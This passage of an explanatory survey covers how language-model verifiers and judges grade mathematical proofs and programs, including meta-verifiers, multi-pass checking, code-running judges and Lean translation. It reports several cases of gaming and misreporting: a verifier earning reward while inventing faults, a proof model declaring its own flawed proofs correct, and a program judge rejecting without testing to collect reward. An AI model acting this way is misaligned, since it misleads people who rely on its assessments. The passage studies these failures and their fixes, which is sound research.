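where s′ is the verifier's score and s is the mathematician's. For a proof that deserves 0.5, the verifier earns 1 for a score of 0.5 and 0.5 for a score of 0 or 1.

This reward depends only on the score, so a verifier can earn all of it while inventing faults. For example, if a proof deserves 0 because it omits a case, a verifier that gives it 0 for a nonexistent algebra mistake still earns the full reward of 1. Anyone who used its analysis to repair the proof would rewrite correct algebra and leave the case missing.

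Shao and colleagues therefore trained a meta-verifier, a model that checks whether a verifier's stated reasons are right. Mathematicians scored a set of the verifier's analyses as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the meta-verifier learned to predict these scores. The researchers then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so the invented mistake in the example would reduce the reward from 1 to 0.

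On proofs kept out of training, the meta-verifier's average quality rating for the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before. Because training had rewarded the verifier for high ratings from the same meta-verifier, some of the gain may come from analyses that the meta-verifier wrongly approves.

Shao and colleagues used the finished verifier to supply the reward for training a model to write proofs. When they asked that model to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to declare the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. To reward honest assessment, they gave the proof's score a weight of 0.76 and the self-assessment 0.24. The table shows the highest reward the model can earn.

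| Verifier's score for the proof | Model's own score | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A model that cannot prove the theorem gets a higher reward if it admits this. If it finds a flaw in its own proof, fixing the flaw brings the highest reward.

As the proofs improved, their errors became subtler and experts took longer to label them. Shao and colleagues automated the labelling too. They ran the verifier many times on each new proof and had the meta-verifier check every analysis that reported a fault. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the analyses with the lowest score, the proof received that score. If it confirmed none of the reported faults, the proof received 1. They sent doubtful cases to experts or discarded them. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling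 entirely.

For the hardest problems, the system kept revising its proofs until one passed all 64 checks or it reached a limit of 16 rounds. Mathematicians who graded the results found that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Every proof that fully solved a problem had passed all 64 checks. These results give little indication of how many valid proofs the verifier rejected.

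### A verifier for university mathematics

In 2026, Kong and colleagues trained a verifier on undergraduate and doctoral-exam problems. Their annotators read each proof to the end and marked the first fatal error, along with any earlier errors that a minor correction would fix. They used the resulting annotations, about 2,000 in total, to train Intern-S2-Preview, a 35-billion-parameter model.

A meta-verifier compared the verifier's analysis with the expert's, and its ratings matched human ratings 96.7% of the time. DeepSeek's meta-verifier has a harder task because it has no expert analysis to consult. The verifier received 1 for finding every relevant error, 0.75 for finding the main one, 0.5 for correctly rejecting a proof but giving poor reasons, and 0 for the wrong verdict.

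Kong and colleagues had chosen difficult proofs for annotation, and most were flawed. Training on them made the verifier reject too many proofs. To balance the data, they had models repair flawed proofs using the experts' corrections, checked the results with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.5, and added about 1,200 repaired proofs as valid examples.

The table shows the effect of each addition on 94 proofs kept out of training. The last column is the harmonic mean of the two rates.

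| Verifier | Valid acceptance rate | Flaw detection rate | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intern-S2-Preview, untrained as a verifier | 76.1% | 51.6% | 61.5% |
| Trained with a reward for the verdict only | 65.5% | 67.3% | 66.4% |
| Trained with a reward for the reasons too | 66.1% | 72.1% | 69.0% |
| With more expert annotations | 56.8% | 79.8% | 66.4% |
| With repaired proofs | 81.4% | 77.0% | 79.1% |
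| With eight passes that must all accept | 79.4% | 85.0% | 82.1% |
| GPT-5.5-xhigh | 63.2% | 80.0% | 70.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 65.0% | 75.8% | 69.9% |

The repaired proofs brought the largest gain, 12.7 points, by restoring the verifier's tendency to accept proofs. Accepting proofs was also where the verifier most clearly beat GPT-5.5-xhigh (GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting). The two models were closer at detecting flaws, where the trained verifier led only with eight passes.

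The verifier was not trained on the 94 proofs, but it was probably trained on other proofs of the same problems. Kong and colleagues' benchmark has several proofs for many of its problems, and they generated extra training proofs for problems in it. They claim only that the verifier generalises to unseen proofs. Training on several failed proofs of a theorem may help a verifier predict where another is likely to go wrong.

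The trained verifier's prompt also includes a reference solution, which the other models did not receive in the benchmark's main ranking. If GPT-5.5-xhigh judged without one here too, the reference may account for part of the gap. The result is good evidence that the verifier can grade new attempts at this benchmark's problems, which is what Kong and colleagues built it to do, but much weaker evidence that it would beat GPT-5.5-xhigh on an unfamiliar theorem.

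### Learning style instead of mathematics

A trained verifier may also learn to recognise features that merely accompany good proofs. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this risk on the Open Proof Corpus, a collection of model-written proofs with human labels. It tested a rule that accepts a proof only if it contains three hyphens in a row and is not about a triangle. The rule was right 65% of the time, more often than GPT-4.1. It worked because models often fail at geometry, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more of the correct proofs, separate sections with hyphens. A tiny classifier with no real understanding of mathematics reached 75%, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4 at 71%. The human labellers were right only about 90% of the time.

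Mahdavi and colleagues then trained a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters on this corpus and tested it on 204 competition proofs from another source. The table gives F1 scores with valid proofs as the positive class.

| Prompt | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 37.2% | 68.8% |
| Strict | 69.3% | 65.4% |

Training made the choice of prompt much less important, but neither trained version beat the untrained model with the strict prompt.

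Mahdavi and colleagues also tested the judge on solutions to 19 problems with numerical answers, with half the solutions to each problem right and half wrong. With the balanced prompt, the share of accepted solutions that had the right answer rose only from 60.4% to 62.6%, which is within the margin of error. They suspect that the model had learned to notice missing justifications and reject more often, rather than to follow the mathematics better. A reward for correct reasons, like the one Kong and colleagues used, should make such shortcuts less effective.

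### Requiring every pass to accept

In their final step, Kong and colleagues ran the verifier eight times on each proof and accepted the proof only if the verifier accepted it every time. Most runs may miss a subtle flaw, but a single run that finds it is enough to reject the proof. If each run independently had a 30% chance of catching a flaw, at least one of the eight would catch it 94% of the time (1 − 0.7⁸). A majority vote would do far worse than a single run in this case, because five or more of the eight would catch the flaw only 6% of the time.

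The rule also rejects more valid proofs than a single pass would. If each pass independently had a 5% chance of rejecting a valid proof, eight passes would reject 34% of valid proofs.

In practice both effects were small. Eight passes raised the flaw detection rate only from 77.0% to 85.0%, and lowered the valid acceptance rate from 81.4% to 79.4%. If the passes had made independent errors at the same rate on every proof, they would have caught practically every flaw and accepted only 0.814⁸, or 19%, of the valid proofs, so they must share most of their mistakes. All eight passes missed about two-thirds of the flaws that a single pass would miss. These figures are rough because there were only 94 test proofs. If half were flawed, the eight-point rise amounts to about four proofs.

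The rule comes from *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions*, which reports a larger gain from a method that also varies what each pass examines. A model first checks the whole proof. If it finds no error, it looks closely at each half, and then each quarter, with the rest of the proof still in view. Three rounds take at most 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 checks, and an obvious error ends the process early. On IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 expert-graded olympiad proofs, this raised GPT-5-mini's flaw detection rate from about 66% to 82% but lowered its rate of accepting valid proofs from 92% to 85%.

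The method's developers examined proofs that the experts had accepted and the models had rejected. In 8 of 10 cases for Gemini 3 Pro and 9 of 20 for GPT-5, the model had found a critical error that the human graders had missed. Only two of the rejections by each model were baseless, compared with 18 of 20 for a small Qwen3 model. Scores on such benchmarks therefore understate the accuracy of the strongest judges, but errors reported by weak ones still need checking.

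Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, combined different models instead of running one model repeatedly. Three cheap open-weight models graded the same 1,000 proofs with a reference solution in the prompt, and a proof counted as valid if the human graders had given it 6 or 7 points out of 7. The flaw detection rates below are approximate because they are calculated from the published precision and recall.

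| Judge | Valid acceptance rate | Flaw detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 95% | 72% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 89% | 82% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 81% | 90% |
| Majority of the three | 91% | 84% |
| All three must accept | 78% | 93% |

Requiring all three models to accept a proof is better if accepting a faulty proof does more harm than rejecting a valid one. Grayzel predicted that this rule would also have the highest overall agreement with human graders on 600 proofs he had not yet examined, but it tied with the other combinations. Human graders had still failed about one in seven of the proofs that all three models passed.

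The reference solution seems to have done much of the work. On a sample of 200 proofs, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the human pass-or-fail decision 87.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 agreed 85.5% of the time, a difference well within the margin of error. Grading one proof cost $0.0016 with the first and $0.16 with the second. (Failing every proof would have scored 71.5%.)

A model's blind spots are a particular problem when it judges its own work. In *TCS-BENCH*, Paparas, van Wijland and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro judge its own proofs in theoretical computer science several times. The votes were unanimous for 93.4% of the proofs it accepted, so the vote count did little to separate good proofs from bad. Critiques by a different Gemini model did much better, and would rank a correct proof above an incorrect one about 85% to 90% of the time.

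### Varying the instructions

A single model can also check a proof several times, with each prompt telling it to look for something different. In April 2026, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues tested this in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* without training any model or supplying reference solutions. They first studied how small models come to accept flawed proofs and found two common patterns.

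A judge model can wrongly accept a proof by repeating its flawed argument. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, copied an invalid combination of inequalities into its own analysis and approved it. A judge can also silently repair the proof. When a proof left part of a case analysis unjustified, the same model made up the missing argument and accepted the proof. Filling gaps is useful when solving a problem, but it leads a grader to give credit for work that the proof doesn't contain.

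Naik and colleagues then had an AI coding agent, Claude Code, search for prompts that avoid these failures. It found 12. One tells the judge to check whether each conclusion follows from its premises, and another to look for a counterexample to every lemma. A third turns silent repair to advantage by telling the judge to state what repairs the proof would need, and to reject it if it needs any. Across 140 flawed proofs, at least one of the 12 prompts led GPT-OSS-120B to the right error in all but three cases. The strictest prompt alone found 108. (GPT-5 Mini had identified the right errors using reference solutions, and the researchers checked only 15 of its annotations by hand.)

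These prompts rejected up to 37% of valid proofs, so requiring every prompt to accept a proof would discard too many valid ones. A second search produced a more balanced set of eight prompts. The judge applies a general grading prompt five times and seven specialised prompts once each, and a proof passes if at least 8 of the 12 verdicts are favourable.

Prompts tuned by Claude Code raised the balanced accuracy of Qwen3.5-35B on ProofBench, a set of olympiad proofs, from 75.5% to 85.2%, above that of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The share of proofs on which Qwen3.5-35B gave the same verdict three times in a row rose from 76.8% to 92.0%. Claude Code had tuned the prompts with a different model on a different set of olympiad proofs, so ProofBench is a fair test of whether they transfer.

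The prompts did not close the gap everywhere. On IMO-GradingBench, GPT-OSS-120B with the 12 calls and Gemini 3.1 Pro with low reasoning effort each accepted 14% of flawed proofs, while GPT-5.2 with high effort accepted 5%.

Much of the gain came from varying the prompts. Repeating the best single prompt 12 times was less accurate and less consistent, even when Naik and colleagues chose the most favourable voting threshold afterwards. Merging all the instructions into one long prompt did about as well as an ordinary prompt. Kong and colleagues gave their verifier the same instructions in all eight passes, which may be why the extra passes added so little.

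Both studies brought a 35-billion-parameter model to about the level of much larger ones, one with prompts and the other with training. But they used different base models, and one graded proofs for olympiad problems while the other graded university mathematics, so their results do not show that training is unnecessary. Writing a set of prompts costs less than collecting 2,000 expert annotations, but the prompted model needs 12 calls per proof, compared with eight for the trained verifier.

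### Proving and judging

Kong and colleagues tested whether the best prover is also the best judge, comparing 11 models on 31 doctoral-level problems for which they had both proving and judging results. In the table, a model gets full credit for rejecting a flawed proof only if its reasons match the expert's.

| Model | Score for its own proofs | Valid acceptance rate | Flaw detection, counting reasons | Harmonic mean |
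|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5-xhigh | 62.1% | 53.3% | 63.7% | 58.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.8% | 96.5% | 47.2% | 63.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 99.5% | 41.4% | 58.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 36.0% | 81.5% | 58.5% | 68.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5.7% | 95.9% | 32.5% | 48.5% |

The best judge, GLM-5.2, was a mediocre prover. Across all 11 models, the rank correlation between proving skill and overall judging skill was only 0.21, where 1 would mean identical rankings. With so few models, this could easily be chance. Proving skill correlated much more strongly with detecting flaws (0.78). Its correlation with accepting valid proofs was negative (−0.49), though that could also be chance.

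On the full set of 888 proofs, GPT-5.5-xhigh wrongly rejected 95 valid ones, 94 of them for trivial matters such as a conventional omission or a harmless choice of notation. Sun describes the same problem in research mathematics, where models often mistake a field's unstated conventions for flaws. A stricter prompt would probably make this worse, but a list of accepted conventions might help.

GPT-5.5-xhigh was a strict judge, but it still accepted 112 flawed proofs. Of these, 99 contained faulty reasoning, an incomplete argument or a wrong reference to an earlier step. As a judge, it overlooked 25 structural faults, such as incomplete arguments, although such faults caused only 2 of the 94 failures in its own proofs.

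GPT-5.5-xhigh also rejected some flawed proofs for the wrong reasons. It rejected 73.3% of the flawed proofs in the full set, but its score fell to 55.1% when the reasons counted too. Across all the models, the average drop was 12.3 points. A wrong reason does no harm if the judge is only filtering out bad proofs, but it does if a person or another model is going to revise the proof.

### Partial credit in olympiads

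Olympiad examiners mark each proof out of 7, so a grader must decide how many points to deduct for each fault. In October 2026, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues tested whether LLMs can do this, using 48 solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*). They made these by planting errors in correct solutions, designing each error to lose particular points under the marking scheme. Two experts then graded every solution.

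The study measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a difference of four points counts 16 times as much as a difference of one. The experts' kappa with each other was 0.76. They gave the same grade 58% of the time and came within one point 85% of the time.

No model matched this. All stayed below 0.70 even with a reference solution and the marking scheme, and the best reached 0.53 without them. Some smaller models did worse with the extra material because they could not follow the reference solution and made up details.

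These results look worse than Grayzel's partly because the task was harder. His judges only had to decide whether a proof passed, and the flawed proofs were written by models. A correct solution with one planted error may be harder to fault than a typical failed attempt. It may also be less like the proofs that judges grade in practice. The sample of 48 solutions to six problems is also small.

Ospanov and colleagues improved the grading with a method called MABGrader. The model first writes a justification for each grade from 0 to 7. It then rates how fair a justification is, on a scale that they convert to between 0 and 1. Rating all eight equally often would waste effort on hopeless grades, so in each round t the method picks the grade with the highest value of

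average rating + c √(2 ln t / n),

where n is the number of times the model has already rated that grade, and c was 0.25 in the main test. The second term favours grades with few ratings. Suppose that in round 10 a grade of 5 has an average of 0.75 from two ratings, and a grade of 3 has 0.50 from one. Their values are 0.75 + 0.38 = 1.13 and 0.50 + 0.54 = 1.04, so the model rates the 5 again.

With 16 rounds, Gemini 3 Pro's agreement with the experts was 0.63, compared with 0.46 for a majority vote over 16 ordinary gradings with the best prompt. For Qwen3.5-27B, the figures were 0.57 and 0.41. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, already the best of the four models tested, stayed at 0.66. The method needs a reference solution and a marking scheme, so it does not apply to new theorems.

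Training on artificial errors had a similar limit. Ospanov and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 generate flawed solutions with known grades and fine-tuned two Qwen3.5 models on them. When the models had the reference and marking scheme, agreement rose from 0.02 to 0.35 for the 9-billion-parameter model and from 0.36 to 0.47 for the 27-billion-parameter one. Without them, neither model exceeded 0.07, even after training. Training apparently made the models better at applying a marking scheme but hardly improved their ability to find errors on their own.

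### When valid proofs are rare

A judge's high benchmark accuracy can be misleading for problems that models seldom solve. Mahdavi and colleagues had GPT-5 judge 48 attempts by a weaker model at two very hard olympiad problems. Every attempt contained a critical error. GPT-5 accepted seven of them, so its accuracy was 85% even though every proof it accepted was wrong. Neither a majority vote over five judgements nor a reference solution fixed the problem.

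Paparas and colleagues built a verifier for research proofs that calls Gemini 3.1 Flash four times, each time with the published proof for comparison, and accepts a proof if at least three responses are favourable. It was over 90% accurate on 100 expert-labelled proofs. The researchers seem to have tuned its prompt on the same 100, so it may do less well on new ones. Half of the 100 were correct, which is a much higher share than a system attempting open problems would produce.

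*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, by Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), gives a formula for what this means for the experts who read whatever the judge accepts. If a share p of the proofs is valid, d is the flaw detection rate and r is the share of valid proofs that the judge rejects, the number of proofs an expert must read for each valid one is

1 + (1 − p)(1 − d) / (p(1 − r)).

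If a judge is 90% accurate on both valid and flawed proofs, and half the proofs it grades are valid, a person must check an average of about 1.1 accepted proofs to find a valid one. When only 1% of the proofs are valid, the average rises to 12.

Nie and colleagues therefore limit the share of valid proofs a judge may reject, then compare how many flawed proofs each judge catches. Their system, OSVerify, separates finding possible errors from confirming them. One model examines the whole proof and successively smaller parts, and lists every possible error. Another considers each suspected error alone and decides whether it is imaginary, real but minor, or serious enough to invalidate the proof. The second model repeats this check several times for each error, and the proof's score is the highest share of runs that judge any one error serious. DeepSeek's meta-verifier did a similar check during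 training, whereas OSVerify does it for every verdict.

The table shows the flaw detection rates of gpt-oss-120b when the judge may reject at most 5% of valid proofs. FirstProof-Eval contains research-level problems, and the other two sets come from competitions.

| Method | Putnam100 | Hard2Verify | FirstProof-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting over repeated judgements | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
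| OSVerify with a trained second model | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |

More votes improved the first method only up to a point, as in the other studies of repeated judging. On the research-level problems, if 1% of proofs were valid, an expert would read about 68 proofs to find one valid proof with voting, and about 40 with the best version of OSVerify. The study does not show how to choose the rejection threshold in advance for a new field, where few labelled proofs exist, so results may be worse in practice.

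*TCSAlgBench* (2026), which also covers theoretical computer science, accepts a proof if at least two of three GPT-5.5 runs judge it correct. All 10 accepted proofs were correct. This is encouraging, but such a small sample is compatible with a true error rate of up to about a quarter among accepted proofs, and it does not measure how often the judge rejected valid ones.

Judges can also help experts with proofs that people have already written. OSVerify flagged mistakes in all 11 of the OpenAI preprints that Nie and colleagues reviewed. It was also part of a larger problem-solving system that helped settle three open conjectures related to the Langlands programme, which links number theory and geometry. Human experts confirmed those proofs before the researchers submitted them for publication.

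## Judges that run code or call a formal proof checker

A language model that reads a flawed argument can end up repeating it, as several of the proof graders did. Some judges write and run code before giving a verdict, because a program's output does not depend on how convincing the argument sounds. For a proof in a formal language, a checker such as Lean can replace the judge's reading entirely.

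### Testing a claim with code

A judge that runs code works in a loop. It picks something in the answer to test, writes a short program and receives the output, then either tests something else or gives its verdict. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, write the record after k rounds as

sₖ = {r₁, c₁, o₁, …, rₖ, cₖ, oₖ},

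where each r is a piece of reasoning, c is the code that follows it and o is the output. The model has the whole record in view at each round, so an unexpected output can change what it tests next.

In one example from the TIR-Judge paper, a user asks for a letter written entirely in capitals, with the letter O appearing at least 40 times. TIR-Judge wrote Python code that counted 58 Os in the first candidate letter and 60 in the second, and found lower-case text in the latter. It correctly chose the first. Qwen3-8B, the model TIR-Judge was trained from, counted without running code and got 23 and 20. It chose the second letter, partly because it wrongly treated 20 as more than 23.

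A numerical check can refute a mathematical claim just as decisively. Suppose a solution states that

1² + 2² + … + n² = n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6.

For n = 1, both sides equal 1. For n = 2, the left side is 5 and the right side is 4, so the formula is false and the judge can reject the step without finding the mistake in its derivation.

A false claim can pass such a check. Suppose another solution claims that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from 0 upwards. A program that tests 0 to 39 will find 40 primes, but n = 40 gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. A finite number of tests proves a general claim only when a theorem shows that those tests are enough. For example, two cubic polynomials that agree at four points agree everywhere. Even when the claim is true, the tests do not show that the solution's argument for it is valid.

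### Adding tools to an existing judge

Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gave a judge three tools without training it. The judge, usually GPT-4o, chooses the better of two responses. It first answers questions about each response, such as whether running code might help, and the answers determine which tools are used. One tool splits the response into claims and searches the web for evidence, following SAFE. Another writes and runs tests for program code, and a third uses the same code interpreter to check calculations. The judge then reads both responses and the tools' findings before choosing. If no tool seems useful, the system falls back on an ordinary judge.

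The table shows how often GPT-4o chose the right response. With the simple prompt, the judge only has to pick the better response, while with the detailed one it also has to write its own answer first.

| Test | Prompt of the ordinary judge | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition programming, 310 pairs | Detailed | 38% | 72% |
| Long factual answers, 100 pairs | Simple | 63% | 81% |
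| Long factual answers, 100 pairs | Detailed | 78% | 80% |
| RewardMATH, 483 pairs | Simple | 75% | 93% |
| RewardMATH, 483 pairs | Detailed | 88% | 93% |

The gain was largest for programming, where every ordinary judge did worse than guessing. People wrote the correct programs and GPT-4 wrote the incorrect ones, so the judges may have favoured code that looked like their own. Running the code removed this preference.

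For the factual test, the researchers planted one to three errors in one of two similar answers. Tools helped a lot when used with the simple prompt, but the better prompt gave most of the same gain without them. Human annotators who expressed a preference were right 77% of the time.

In mathematics, the tools helped on RewardMATH. But on 116 grade-school problems that GPT-4o had failed to solve, the system was right only about 56% of the time, and the detailed prompt did better without tools.

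Tools can also lower accuracy on easy tasks. GPT-4-class judges were already more than 97% accurate on simple programming problems, and tools lowered their accuracy by up to nine points. Findeis and colleagues also examined 30 errors on chat and safety comparisons and found that the system had chosen an unsuitable tool in nine. For example, it checked the facts in responses to a dangerous request when it should have preferred the refusal.

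The steps around the tools were essential. With only a code interpreter and web search, GPT-4o did not become noticeably more accurate, and it often failed to return a readable verdict.

Findeis and colleagues warn that tools add cost and complexity. Fact-checking, for example, takes one model call to split a response into claims, then at least two more calls and up to three searches for each claim. A response with 20 claims needs at least 41 calls and up to 60 searches, and the response it is being compared with must be checked separately. An ordinary judge compares both responses in a single call.

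### Learning when to run code

Xu and colleagues, most of them at Google, used reinforcement learning to teach a judge model, TIR-Judge, when to run code. The training set had about 26,000 items covering mathematics, programming, instruction-following, general chat and safety. The judge earned 0 for a wrong verdict and 1 for a correct one if its code ran without errors, it ran code no more than three times and its output had the right format. A correct verdict that failed any of these conditions earned 0.1. On chat and safety items, the judge earned the full reward only if it ran no code.

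One version of TIR-Judge first learned from 10,000 examples written by Gemini 2.5 Flash. Another, TIR-Judge-Zero, learned from its own output. After a first round of reinforcement learning, the researchers kept the records that were correct and free of errors, fine-tuned the original model on them, and repeated the process. The two versions performed about equally well.

The table shows accuracy at choosing the better of two responses, where guessing would score 50%. The first column is an average over five kinds of task with checkable answers, and the next two columns give the results for two of those five. RRM is a larger judge trained to reason only in text.

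| Judge | Five-task average | Mathematics | Following instructions | Judging programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 65.5% | 80.2% | 58.4% | 60.8% |
| Qwen3-8B with code, untrained | 65.7% | 85.2% | 60.8% | 54.9% |
| TIR-Judge-Zero, 8 billion parameters | 75.7% | 94.0% | 80.8% | 69.3% |
| RRM, 32 billion parameters | 75.3% | 94.3% | 60.2% | 76.3% |

The ability to run code hardly changed the untrained model's average score and made it worse at judging programs. After training, the judge's clearest advantage was in checking whether a response followed instructions, because instructions often involve counting words or letters. The larger text-only judge did equally well on mathematics and better on programs.

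Some of the improvement came from the training itself, so Xu and colleagues trained another judge on the same data that could not run code. The judge that could run code was better at reasoning and instruction-following but slightly worse at chat and safety.

Running Python also does not give a judge factual knowledge it lacks. When choosing the best of several responses, TIR-Judge-Zero beat Claude Opus 4 on mathematics (84.1% to 74.9%) but did much worse on factual questions (64.8% to 82.7%).

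### Planning the checks first

*AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, April 2026) presents a verifier for mathematical solutions. The verifier first lists what to check, then works through the list, running Python up to three times, and finally reviews its findings and gives a verdict.

The verifier checks a solution in two passes. The forward pass checks whether each step follows from the previous ones. The backward pass starts from the final answer and checks whether it meets all the conditions of the problem. For example, this pass could catch a negative length that the algebra allows but the problem does not.

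The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 15,000 synthetic examples of successful verification, then used reinforcement learning on another 50,000 samples, with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. To test the verifier, they had another model write 128 solutions to each problem, and the verifier chose the one it was most confident in. The table shows how often the chosen solution was correct. MATH500 consists of competition problems, and Gaokao 2023 comes from the Chinese university entrance exam.

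| Verifier | MATH500 | Gaokao 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B with an ordinary prompt | 72.4% | 51.9% |
| AgentV-RL without Python | 77.4% | 55.1% |
| AgentV-RL with Python | 79.0% | 57.4% |

Python accounted for only 1.6 of the 6.6 points the method gained on MATH500 and 2.3 of the 5.5 it gained on Gaokao 2023. The verifier used no code in at least half of its wrong verdicts, so it may have missed chances to test doubtful steps.

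A process reward model with 7 billion parameters scored lower than AgentV-RL on MATH500 (70.2%) but slightly higher on the grade-school problems of GSM8K (95.4% to 93.3%), so AgentV-RL's extra checking is probably wasted on easy problems. In the researchers' test, AgentV-RL wrote 8,349 tokens per solution and took 323 seconds, compared with 2,560 tokens and 119 seconds for the ordinary prompt. Running only one of its two passes roughly halves the computation.

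### Requiring a counterexample

A judge rewarded only for its verdict may stop testing. Deng, Li and colleagues (*Beyond the Verdict*, 2026) observed this while training Arbiter, a judge of competition programs. Since 85% of the training programs were faulty, the judge could earn a high reward by rejecting programs without testing them. Its code runs fell from 4.9 per program to less than one, and its accuracy on a separate set of programs stayed below 60%.

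Most of Arbiter's reward for rejecting a faulty program therefore depends on a counterexample, an input on which the program fails. Arbiter submits a verdict, an explanation and code that generates the input. A separate system then checks that the problem allows this input and that the program fails on it. A correct rejection alone earns 0.05 out of 1, and an input that breaks the program earns another 0.75. A working program has no counterexample to find, so correctly accepting one earns the full 1, even if the verdict was a guess.

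The table compares Arbiter with the model it was trained from and with a larger general-purpose model. The first column covers 900 programs, a third of them correct, and the second also includes faulty programs from another collection.

| Judge | Correct verdicts | Faulty programs broken |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B without tools | 65.1% | 16.1% |
| Qwen3.6-35B with code, untrained | 71.4% | 40.6% |
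| Arbiter | 87.4% | 62.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 without tools | 86.1% | 75.7% |

Rejecting every program would give about 67% correct verdicts, so the untrained model was barely useful for deciding which programs to accept, even when it could run code. Claude Opus 4.8, without running any code, found more counterexamples than Arbiter. But training and running code allowed Arbiter, a much smaller model, to give equally accurate verdicts.

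The counterexample search also makes Arbiter's feedback more useful. Deng and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B revise its programs for the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics. The model's expected score was 385 points with Arbiter's feedback, above the gold-medal threshold, compared with 335 with feedback from a standard online judging system and the same limit on submissions.

When an agent's work leaves a record in a file or database, a program can often check the result without a judge. *OpenComputer* (2026) tests agents that use desktop software. Programs that inspected the software's final state matched human verdicts on 113 of 120 tasks, while a language model working from screenshots matched them on 95. Some mistakes are tiny on screen, such as two entries typed into one spreadsheet cell instead of separate cells.

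Fixed programs can fail too. *Agent World Model* (2026) trains agents in simulated environments, where faults could make a program reject a completed task. The best results came from giving the program's findings to a language model, which then made the decision.

### Judging tool use without running the tools

Some scientific tools are too slow to run for every verdict; a search for similar proteins can take several minutes. *Sci-PRM* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, June 2026) describes a process reward model that scores scientific solutions without running the tools itself. For a step that uses a tool, the model learns to judge whether the tool was suitable, whether the call was correct, and whether the output was interpreted properly.

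The researchers did run the tools when creating the training data, which contains 17,818 solutions and 86,314 steps in biology, chemistry, physics and earth science. They labelled a step as wrong if its code crashed or took more than 300 seconds, or if its search returned nothing. They labelled the other steps using sampled continuations, as Math-Shepherd does, so some wrong steps may be labelled correct. The judge is a fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B.

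| Judge | F1, steps with tools | F1, steps without tools |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.2% | 60.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 49.6% | 76.9% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 53.4% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55.9% | 78.6% |
| Sci-PRM | 56.2% | 83.3% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that general-purpose judges have particular trouble with tools, but random guessing also scores about 26 points lower on steps with tools, so much of the gap may come from a different mix of correct and incorrect steps. Sci-PRM's lead over Gemini 3 Flash on steps with tools is negligible.

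The argument for Sci-PRM depends more on speed. On steps that used tools to analyse biological molecules, Qwen3-VL-8B was 51% accurate. Running the code raised this to 86% but took an average of 283 seconds. Sci-PRM reached 76% in under a second. It therefore suits training runs and first screenings, which need thousands of verdicts. For a final check, running the code may be worth the wait.

Sci-PRM also improved the solutions that other models produced. Using it to choose among solutions by Qwen3-VL-8B raised accuracy on ChemBench, a chemistry test, from 60.1% to 66.2%, compared with 64.7% for a majority vote. Using it as the reward in training raised accuracy on Mol-Instructions, a test about biological molecules, to 54.6%, compared with 40.2% when the reward depended only on the final answer. Mol-Instructions also supplied training problems for Sci-PRM, which may have contributed to this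 advantage. On the other two tests, the advantage was 3.7 and 0.9 points.

Its verdicts on citations were less balanced. It detected 88% of fabricated papers but accepted only 54% of real ones.

### Translating a proof into Lean

To check an ordinary proof with Lean, a person or a language model first translates the theorem and the argument into Lean's language, and Lean then accepts or rejects the result. The evaluator must also check that the translation adds no axioms, since an added axiom could be the conclusion itself.

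It is harder to check that the formal theorem means the same as the original. Consider the claim that a − b is never negative when a and b are whole numbers from 0 upwards, which is false because 3 − 5 = −2. Lean's subtraction for these numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Lean will therefore accept a proof of the most obvious translation, which is true for Lean's subtraction but not for ordinary subtraction.

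A correct theorem does not guarantee that the original proof was sound either. If the translator fills a gap in the argument, Lean accepts the repaired version. A rejection may also result from an error in the translation rather than in the proof, as with the step labels in *LeanPRM*.

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) relies largely on programs to certify Levent Alpöge's 17-million-line proof. The code compiled, several independent checkers accepted the proof, and two tools confirmed that it proves exactly the statement in Mathlib, the mathematics library for Lean. People had to judge whether that statement correctly expresses the hypothesis, and experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted it.

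Most research proofs are not available in Lean. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, point out that formal libraries lack many of the concepts used in current research, and that formalizing a research result can take experts months or years, even with AI help.

### Pseudo-formalisation
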